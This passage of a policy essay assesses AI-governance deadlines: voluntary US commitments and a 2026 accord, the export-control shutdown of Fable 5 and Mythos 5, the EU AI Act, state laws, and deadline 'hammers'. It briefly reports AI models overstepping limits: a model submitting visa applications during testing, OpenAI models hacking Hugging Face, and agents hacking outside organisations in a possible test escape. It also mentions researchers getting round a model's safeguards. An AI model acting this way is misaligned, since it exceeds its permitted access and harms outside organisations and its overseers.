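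The scores could also be too high. The commitments were often worded so vaguely that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either. Among the eight that did, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

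It is hard to tell how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, while those that joined in September 2023 scored about 44%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. In that case, the high scores partly reflect which companies the White House approached first.

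The original July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders could have released one model after another without any of them being covered. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few others joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company describes which dangers from its models it would consider intolerable, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model comes too close to posing one. This commitment was easier to check than most of the 2023 promises because it had a deadline and called for a single document that anyone could look for.

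The deadline seems to have influenced some companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time but did not publish a final version until August 2025. Others, such as the French developer Mistral, appear to have missed the deadline altogether.

The deadline can't explain why the three leading developers wrote their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The commitments may be part of the reason the companies kept improving these documents.

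The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also helped by publishing technical reports on how to implement such frameworks. Its six members had the six highest scores for the 2023 commitments, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. But the members are also among the largest and richest developers, so membership itself may have contributed little to their scores.

Publishing a framework is fairly weak evidence that a company has changed its conduct. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite them later, and a framework affects a release only if managers follow it when a test goes badly. The Seoul deadline is therefore good evidence that a deadline can get companies to publish a document, but much weaker evidence that it can get them to delay a profitable model.

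### The September 2026 accord

Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All but SpaceX had also made the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71%, although Nvidia scored only 50%. The accord therefore mostly covers companies with a fairly good record. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 commitments and scored above average.

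Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of the accord: the controls, internal monitoring, the external audit and the board committee. The controls include checking that models don't hack into other systems, and the staff who oversee the controls are supposed to have enough authority to make them work. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to Duball.

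President Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it has three vice chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Those 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of and accountability for models.

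The task force had issued its first instruction a few days before that meeting. A State Department spokesman had disclosed that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while the company was testing it, and the task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

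Emil Michael of the defence department, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director are to run a working group on the accord. But participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what officials would do to a company that reported an incident late.

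The companies accepted their first dates on 3 December, 65 days after they signed the accord.

| Due | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company will keep to the timeline |
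| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What the committee will do if it finds a problem |

Most of these are first steps. The companies have no date for finishing an audit and face no stated penalty for missing any of the deadlines. Faisal (2026) also notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" of model behaviour that the controls are supposed to monitor. Without a definition, a company could pick areas where its controls already work well.

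The audit is the most promising part of the accord because it could let an outsider see how a company builds and tests its models. Its value depends on details the companies have not announced, such as whether the auditor can see unreleased models and whether anyone outside the company will read the results. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too critical.

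The task force's timetable makes it harder for officials to learn from the audits. An auditor hired on 31 December would have just over six weeks to work before the task force's 120 days end. Officials will probably have to decide how to handle AI before they see any substantial audit findings, unless the companies hire early or the task force gets more time.

The December dates still improve on the 2023 commitments, because a company that has no auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a clear target, and reporters can ask all six for a name. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the meeting as adding "heft" to a nonbinding agreement. But the companies didn't adopt another remedy that Wang and colleagues had proposed, a public report on what each company had done, published six months after signing. For the accord,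 that report would be due at the end of March 2027 and would show much more than an auditor's name.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. By June the company and the government were already fighting over the designation in court.

Then Amazon researchers reportedly got around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, and had it do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Officials worried that attackers could do the same. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and that defenders routinely did such work. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

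On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more capable, restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials spent hours "begging them" to cooperate.

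CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Commerce did not order a worldwide shutdown. But Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, whom the government had not barred.

Two weeks of private talks followed. In late June officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to DW. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

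The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic made several concessions in exchange for the removal of the licence requirement. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic also added safeguards against the weakness that the Amazon researchers had found.

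Anthropic fixed a specific flaw and promised to report misuse, which are the kinds of changes an oversight system should produce. But only the company and the government know the full terms, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping them. It is also unclear how much safer the fix made anyone if other available models had the same abilities.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline, and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request.

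OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request delayed the general release by at least 12 days.

This is unusually good evidence that the government changed what a company did, because Altman publicly described what OpenAI would have done otherwise. The delay also set back a company in close competition with others, though it was less than half as long as the 30 days of early access the June executive order allows. Officials made the request more than a month before the voluntary framework required by that order was due, so they had no published procedure to follow.

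The benefit of the delay is harder to assess because OpenAI and the officials did not disclose what anyone tested during those 12 days, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. The trusted partners may have used the time to strengthen their own systems, but there is no public account of that either.

### Executive speed or an unpredictable threat

Supporters of executive action can reasonably point to how fast the government acted. It got a model it considered dangerous taken offline on the day it gave the order, and it got a second developer to limit a launch without an order. If a model were about to enable serious attacks, even a few days' delay could matter.

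However, the speed had little to do with executive orders or their deadlines. Commerce relied on export-control law, and the main tasks in the June executive order were not due until August. According to the White House official, Commerce used its legal power after hours of requests had failed. If that account is accurate, voluntary cooperation failed when the government considered it most urgent.

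The shutdown was also a crude response to one weakness in a model's safeguards. Reaching terms took 19 days, and those terms might have been possible without a shutdown if Anthropic had known in advance what the government would accept.

Conner's explanation is that OpenAI feared the same treatment as Anthropic. This fits the timing, since OpenAI accepted the limited launch while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, also concluded from the GPT-5.6 episode that the government was applying a new policy to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

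The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. The company described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government, and it had let the AI Safety Institute examine its models long before anyone threatened a developer with export controls. It also does business with the Defense Department and may have wanted to stay on good terms with it. Some of its staff may have agreed that a gradual launch was safer. But Altman's complaint makes it unlikely that OpenAI would have limited the launch without being asked.

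If a company refused such a request and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the arrangement is really voluntary. No such refusal seems to have become public. Until one does, the threat better explains why a company would accept an expensive delay, although companies clearly cooperated in milder ways without it.

Even if the threat works, officials can't rely on it for routine oversight as long as developers don't know what would trigger an order. Anthropic's testing agreement with the Commerce Department did not protect the company from an order by the same department.

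Export controls may also become less effective as companies adapt. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says developers need to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with a reliable check could obey a similar Commerce order by blocking only foreign nationals. A dangerous model would then stay available to anyone in the United States who passed the check, including criminals.

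### What companies would have done anyway

According to Rugaber and colleagues, when the companies signed the accord, they were already taking some of its steps in some form or had promised to. Some had also agreed to outside assessors before the White House set the December dates, and could simply name one of those assessors as their auditor.

The companies accepted the deadline for hiring an auditor only 28 days before it, which suggests that at least some of them had already prepared. In that time, which included Christmas, a company starting from nothing would have had to find a qualified firm, agree on access to secret information and sign a contract.

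Companies also had other reasons to become more careful in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face, and a group of lawyers had brought a class action over it. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security warnings months before the hack. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company facing such legal risks might well hire an outside auditor to reassure investors, customers or a court.

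OpenAI made a more costly decision without a White House deadline. On 28 September, the day before the companies signed the accord, it halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. OpenAI may have had the coming White House meeting in mind, and officials may have pressed it privately. But the decision shows that a developer can have its own reasons to stop a release, so officials shouldn't automatically get the credit when one does.

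A voluntary deadline can still be useful for measures that a company had already planned. It can get them done sooner, as the Paris summit seems to have done for some of the safety frameworks. It can also make them harder to abandon, because a company that quietly dismissed its auditor next year would be breaking a promise to the President as well as changing its own policy. And it can spread the practices of more careful developers to other developers.

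The less careful signatories will therefore provide better evidence of the accord's effect than OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia and Meta had no public evidence of how they protected model weights in 2024, and xAI was late with its final safety framework. If all three have capable auditors working early in 2027, with access to models before release, the accord will probably have had some effect. But they could meet the same deadline with little effort by hiring auditors who see only written policies.

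## Whether legislation is more reliable

The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, and California and New York have since passed narrower ones on frontier models. So far these laws have been harder to undo than President Biden's AI orders, and the European law gives officials powers that no US order has. But public bodies missed most of the European law's main deadlines, and an amendment postponed some of its largest obligations less than a week before they were due to apply.

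### The AI Act's deadlines

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Developers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, have separate duties. The original proposal had no chapter on such models, but the Parliament and the member governments added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

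Some duties under the Act start on a set date without any official having to do anything. The first bans took effect this way on 2 February 2025, and the duties of model developers on 2 August 2025. The record is much worse for deadlines that required someone to write a document or set up an authority.

| Task | Who had to act | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name bodies that protect fundamental rights | Member states | 2 November 2024 | All 27 by June 2026, but exact dates unconfirmed |
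| Technical standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one in October 2026, most still unfinished |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Name national authorities to enforce the Act | Member states | 2 August 2025 | 9 of 27 by 17 June 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 |

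The code of practice, which matters most for frontier models, explains how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are binding. The code was 69 days late, which left developers just over three weeks to study it before those duties began. It is public, unlike the framework that US officials wrote under the June 2026 order.

The standards are the furthest behind schedule. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out the requirements for itself. The Commission set the deadlines when it requested the standards in May 2023, so these dates came from an executive body rather than the legislature. The first standard, on quality management, came out 18 months after the original deadline. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet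 asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

Most member states also missed the deadline for naming authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that by mid-June 2026 nine states had named both of the required authorities. Another 12, including France and Germany, had done part of the work or had a bill pending, and six had named neither. Three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) acted under laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six of the 27 states (22%) were on time. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points, which were due on the same date, had only eight entries in March 2026. These delays affect frontier models less than other AI, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally.

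Companies also had to wait for guidelines on whether their systems counted as high-risk. The Commission missed the February 2026 deadline and then a second date, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that it released a draft for public comment in May. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

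### How the EU moved its own dates

The Commission proposed changing the Act in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to digital laws known as the digital omnibus. This led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules. Its preamble gives two main reasons: the standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. Companies got more time because public bodies had missed their deadlines.

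The table shows where the main dates stood on 5 December 2026.

| Obligation | Original date | Current date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | In force |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | In force |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | In force |
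| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| At least one supervised test environment for AI in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 | Not yet due, and now voluntary |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
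| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |

The amendment left the rules for frontier models on schedule. It also added a ban, so it did more than weaken the law.

But it came very late. Member governments gave their final approval on 29 June, and the text took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied, according to the law firm Garrigues. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move but was still legally binding. US companies had a similar experience in 2025, when the Commerce Department dropped the chip-export rule two days before they had to comply.

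The delay will also leave some products outside the rules for longer than 16 months. A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo considers the high-risk rules excessive and wanted the EU to fix them. A supporter of the rules could make the same complaint, since the delay doesn't finish the standards. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will have the same reason to postpone the rules as it did in 2026.

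### European powers over frontier models

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information. Under the June 2026 US order, by contrast, a developer can decline to let officials see its model.

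Developers of the most advanced models must also tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce the risks. They had these duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes that year as a period of voluntary compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the code of practice. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers signed, and that the AI Office received information from them and discussed with them how to handle risks better.

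Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it does. This is an advantage over a purely voluntary arrangement, in which a company that refuses to take part has no duties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks got extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

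A harder case arose almost immediately, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during testing. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, but that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches.

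Europe's powers are much stronger than those under the June 2026 US order, but they may have the same gap for accidents during development.

The AI Office also calls discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and turns to formal powers if they fail. An association of small technology companies complained that Europe had met the first of these intrusions with "silence", Tech Policy Press reported. After four months, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model. It is too early to tell much from this about how the Commission will use its powers, but the US Commerce Department, by contrast, got Fable 5 taken offline within a day.

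### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
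- publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives officials no power to test a model or stop its release.

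California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own safety framework, which under the Seoul commitments only meant breaking a promise. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied it. The group could make the accusation because the framework was public, but only the attorney general can ask a court for penalties.

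Companies have published documents under the law. Anthropic, for instance, released a compliance framework in December 2025, but it already had a safety policy for two years before that, so the framework is weak evidence of a change in conduct. The incident reports would be more informative, but they are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of them starting in 2027.

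New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has already been weakened. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

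The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In his December 2025 order, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that have them.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. To remove SB 53, the administration would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to override it. Until one of those happens, companies have to comply. Congress is probably the greater threat to these laws, because a single federal statute could replace both, even if the replacement were weaker.

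### Bills in Congress and in Britain

Members of Congress have introduced several frontier AI bills, including the one by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, but none has become law. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in 2026, as early attempts to address questions such as how the government may restrict a model and who reviews the government's decision. Neither appears to have passed. Mills reports that in September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

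Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to start again. People who want to rely only on legislation therefore have to either accept that frontier models may have no federal oversight for some time or allow executive action in the meantime.

Britain has been waiting even longer for its bill. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government included the plan in its legislative programme that July. Ministers expected a short bill within months. They postponed it in early 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and later that year decided on a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

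Andy Burnham, the current Prime Minister, has not set a date either. According to his office, he called on other countries on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest government testing bodies, though it has no statutory basis. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. An executive programme can therefore survive a change of party if both parties want it and keep funding it. The institute tests frontier models with companies' consent and publishes many of its results, but it can't make a company hand over a model.

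Britain's experience also gives some support to the worry that a voluntary programme takes pressure off legislators. Ministers could more easily postpone the bill because officials were already testing models. But the copyright dispute and the government's wish to stay close to Washington may explain the delay just as well.

### How laws compare with orders

Deadlines in legislation have not been met more reliably than those in executive orders. In the broadest count, US agencies met slightly fewer than half of the deadlines set by Congress, and the main tasks under the EU's AI Act were no more punctual. Agencies did better on the 2023 US executive order, although auditors examined a favourable selection of its tasks. The AI Act's tasks were also harder, since they involved 27 governments and new technical standards.

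Laws do have an advantage when companies' duties start automatically. The AI Act's duties for model developers and SB 53 both took effect on the planned date. SB 53 requires companies to write their own frameworks, so its start didn't depend on an agency finishing a rule. The AI Act's high-risk rules depended on documents from other bodies and were delayed when those documents were late.

Lawmaking is also usually slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before it gained the power to enforce the rules on frontier models, while the White House issued its June 2026 order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, but it is a much narrower law and came after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

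A law's clearest advantage is that one person can't easily remove it. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, and the reporting duty for frontier developers ended with it. Amending the AI Act required the agreement of the Parliament and the member governments and took about eight months, and the amendments left the rules on frontier models intact. SB 53 has stayed in force despite the President's open hostility to state AI laws. But the AI Act is little more than two years old and SB 53 has been in effect for 11 months, so neither has yet faced the kind of political change that ended the 2023 order.

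Companies can also challenge a law in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a US law that required government approval before a company released a model could survive such a challenge if Congress drafted it carefully. A company could argue that the law violated its First Amendment right to free speech, because courts have sometimes treated software as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence for an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed with him, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and they expect courts to allow an approval law even where the amendment applies. A law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government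 would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

These risks don't favour executive orders over laws. Bernstein was fighting an export control, and the Commerce Department used the same kind of measure against Fable 5, so a company could raise a free-speech objection to the department's action too. Mark and Scher also point out that courts expect Congress to grant powers of great economic and political importance explicitly. An approval system without a statute would therefore be easier to strike down. But even with a statute, they expect the largest obstacle to be agencies' rulemaking procedures, which may be too slow for AI. After Congress passes a sound law, the rules needed to make it work could take another year or two.

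A law can improve oversight by giving officials powers they need. The AI Office can insist on seeing a model, which no US agency can do under the June order. But the office has published too little to show whether it has the staff and expertise to find a dangerous capability. Giving the work to a weak agency by law doesn't make the agency stronger. The Schatz–Warner board, for example, would sit in the same department as CAISSI, the weakened US testing centre.

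There is the least evidence on companies' conduct. Most large developers signed the European code before anyone could fine them for breaking the rules behind it, and several had safety frameworks before California required one. The largest visible changes were the Fable 5 shutdown and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in the United States. The shutdown relied on an export-control law Congress had passed, so it doesn't show that executive action works without legislation.

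Companies that resist legislation will provide better evidence of whether it changes what companies do. If the AI Office makes Meta change how it tests a model, or California wins a penalty from a developer that ignored its own framework, it would be hard to argue that the company had planned that outcome anyway.

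## What makes a deadline more likely to be kept

Many of the deadlines that agencies missed had no penalty for lateness or no funding for the work. A President can fix some of this alone by designing deadlines better, but the strongest remedies need Congress or a court.

### Default penalty clauses

A default penalty clause, often called a hammer, automatically triggers a consequence if an agency misses its deadline. The best-documented example comes from US hazardous-waste law.

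In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act and gave EPA 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste. EPA missed the deadline and issued the rules between 1980 and 1982, after a lawsuit. *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991) attributes the delay to the low priority the Carter administration gave to funding the programme. In 1984 Congress added 76 new deadlines, eight of them with "hammers", provisions that take effect automatically if the agency misses the deadline. Porter (1986), who ran EPA's waste programmes, called the hammers "typically more draconian" than what the agency normally required.

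The main hammer applied to landfills and other disposal on land. EPA had to set treatment standards, which specify what a company must do to make a waste less toxic before burying it. If EPA missed the final date for a waste, companies could no longer dispose of it on land, even after treating it, unless they could show that it would never leak out. The companies that ran chemical plants and refineries therefore wanted EPA to finish on time.

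Congress did not attach the same penalty to every waste. The table draws on EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989), a 1990 EPA press release and EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

| Wastes | Due | Penalty if EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Total ban | Issued standards the day before |
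| Liquids with cyanides, heavy metals and similar dangers | 8 July 1987 | Total ban | Issued standards that day for some, and let the ban apply to the rest |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Weaker limits until May 1990 | Set standards for some |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Weaker limits until May 1990 | Set standards for some |
| Everything left over | 8 May 1990 | Total ban | Issued the last rule that day |
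| Wastes listed after 1984 | Six months after listing | None | Missed the deadline, was sued, and issued rules between 1991 and 1998 |

EPA left about three quarters of its treatment standards for the deadline backed by a total ban, which it met. By March 1990 it had set standards for only 121 wastes and had more than 415 to go, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* (1990). The weaker penalty let companies keep using modern landfills if they certified that they had looked for a better treatment. Hill, an EPA lawyer, was therefore too generous in writing that the hammers worked and that EPA issued all of its standards on time. The severity of the penalty seems to have mattered, although EPA also had over five years for the last of the old wastes and only six months for each new one.

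The other deadlines in the 1984 law show a similar difference. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) found that by April 1988 EPA had completed three of the four due tasks that had hammers, and 24 of the 62 (39%) that didn't. The fourth task with a hammer was to decide 150 petitions from companies that wanted EPA to stop treating their waste as hazardous. EPA decided 147 on time, and the other three lost their temporary exemption. Four tasks is a small sample, and EPA may have finished some of the 24 late.

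A hammer can also help an agency that already wants to act. In *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, Magill (1995) studied the hammer in a 1990 food labeling law and concluded that it pushed the FDA to settle difficult questions and strengthened the agency against food companies and other parts of the executive branch.

The main criticism is that hammers and other deadlines draw staff away from work without deadlines. EPA estimated that about 2,500 of 5,000 waste facilities might be leaking, but it had set no goals for cleaning them up, partly because tasks with deadlines came first. GAO preferred measurable goals and a long-term plan. The work EPA finished on time also had problems. A court made EPA reconsider part of its May 1990 rule, although Congress reversed some of that in 1996 and restored EPA's original approach to certain wastewater (Federal Register 1996).

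Someone also has to enforce the penalty. Under the 1984 law, disposal sites had to certify by November 1985 that they met certain requirements, or close. According to EJnet, an activist newsletter citing GAO, 995 of 1,538 sites did not certify. GAO checked 458 of them the following September, and only two had closed.

Legislators can also remove a hammer provision, which sets a consequence that takes effect automatically if a deadline is missed. The start date of the EU's high-risk AI rules worked in much the same way, because it applied whether or not the technical standards were ready, and the EU postponed it.

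An executive order can set a default for the government's own work that applies if an agency misses its deadline, though banning a company's product would take a statute. The June 2026 order, for example, could have provided that if the NSA had not set its threshold by 1 August, every model above a stated amount of training computation would count as covered until the agency set one. Companies could still have declined to take part, and the President could have waived the default at any time.

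Congress could require developers to give officials 30 days of access to each new model until an agency publishes its own testing rules. Companies that disliked this requirement would press the agency to finish its rules. If a missed deadline instead leaves companies with no duties, they benefit from the delay.

### Court-supervised schedules

The 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act required the FDA to propose or finish seven sets of rules by deadlines between October 2011 and July 2012. The FDA missed the deadlines, and two advocacy groups sued in August 2012. The FDA replied that it had too few specialists to write so many major rules at once and had chosen four to do first.

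In *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* (2013), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the FDA. She held that because Congress had set the dates, the court could not excuse the delay by weighing it against the FDA's other priorities. According to Food Safety Magazine, she also wrote that any new schedule of her own "will necessarily be arbitrary" and that rushed rules would not make food safer. She told the two sides to propose a schedule together.

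The FDA offered only "target timeframes" that fell in 2015 and 2016, which Hamilton rejected as inadequate. She ordered the agency to publish all the final rules by 30 June 2015. The FDA appealed, then agreed in a February 2014 settlement to deadlines between August 2015 and May 2016. Carvajal (2014), in *New Schedule Set for Issuance of FSMA Rules*, notes that the FDA could get more time if the other side agreed or if it showed the court good cause.

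The FDA published the last rule, on deliberate contamination of food, a few days before its deadline of 31 May 2016, according to Mintz's *The Last Set of Major FSMA Regulations Are Done!* (2016). Congress had wanted that rule by July 2012. Companies generally had until July 2019 to comply, according to Keller and Heckman's *FSMA Final Rule Watch Intentional Adulteration* (2016).

The settlement dates fell within the period the FDA itself had proposed, so the lawsuit may have done more to hold the FDA to its own plan than to make the agency move faster. That is still useful to anyone who has to prepare for the rules, but the first of the new dates came three years after the lawsuit. Advocates also had to sue again in 2018 over the same law's food-tracing requirements, according to Mondaq's *Settlement Reached in Lawsuit to Compel FDA to Implement FSMA Traceability Provisions*.

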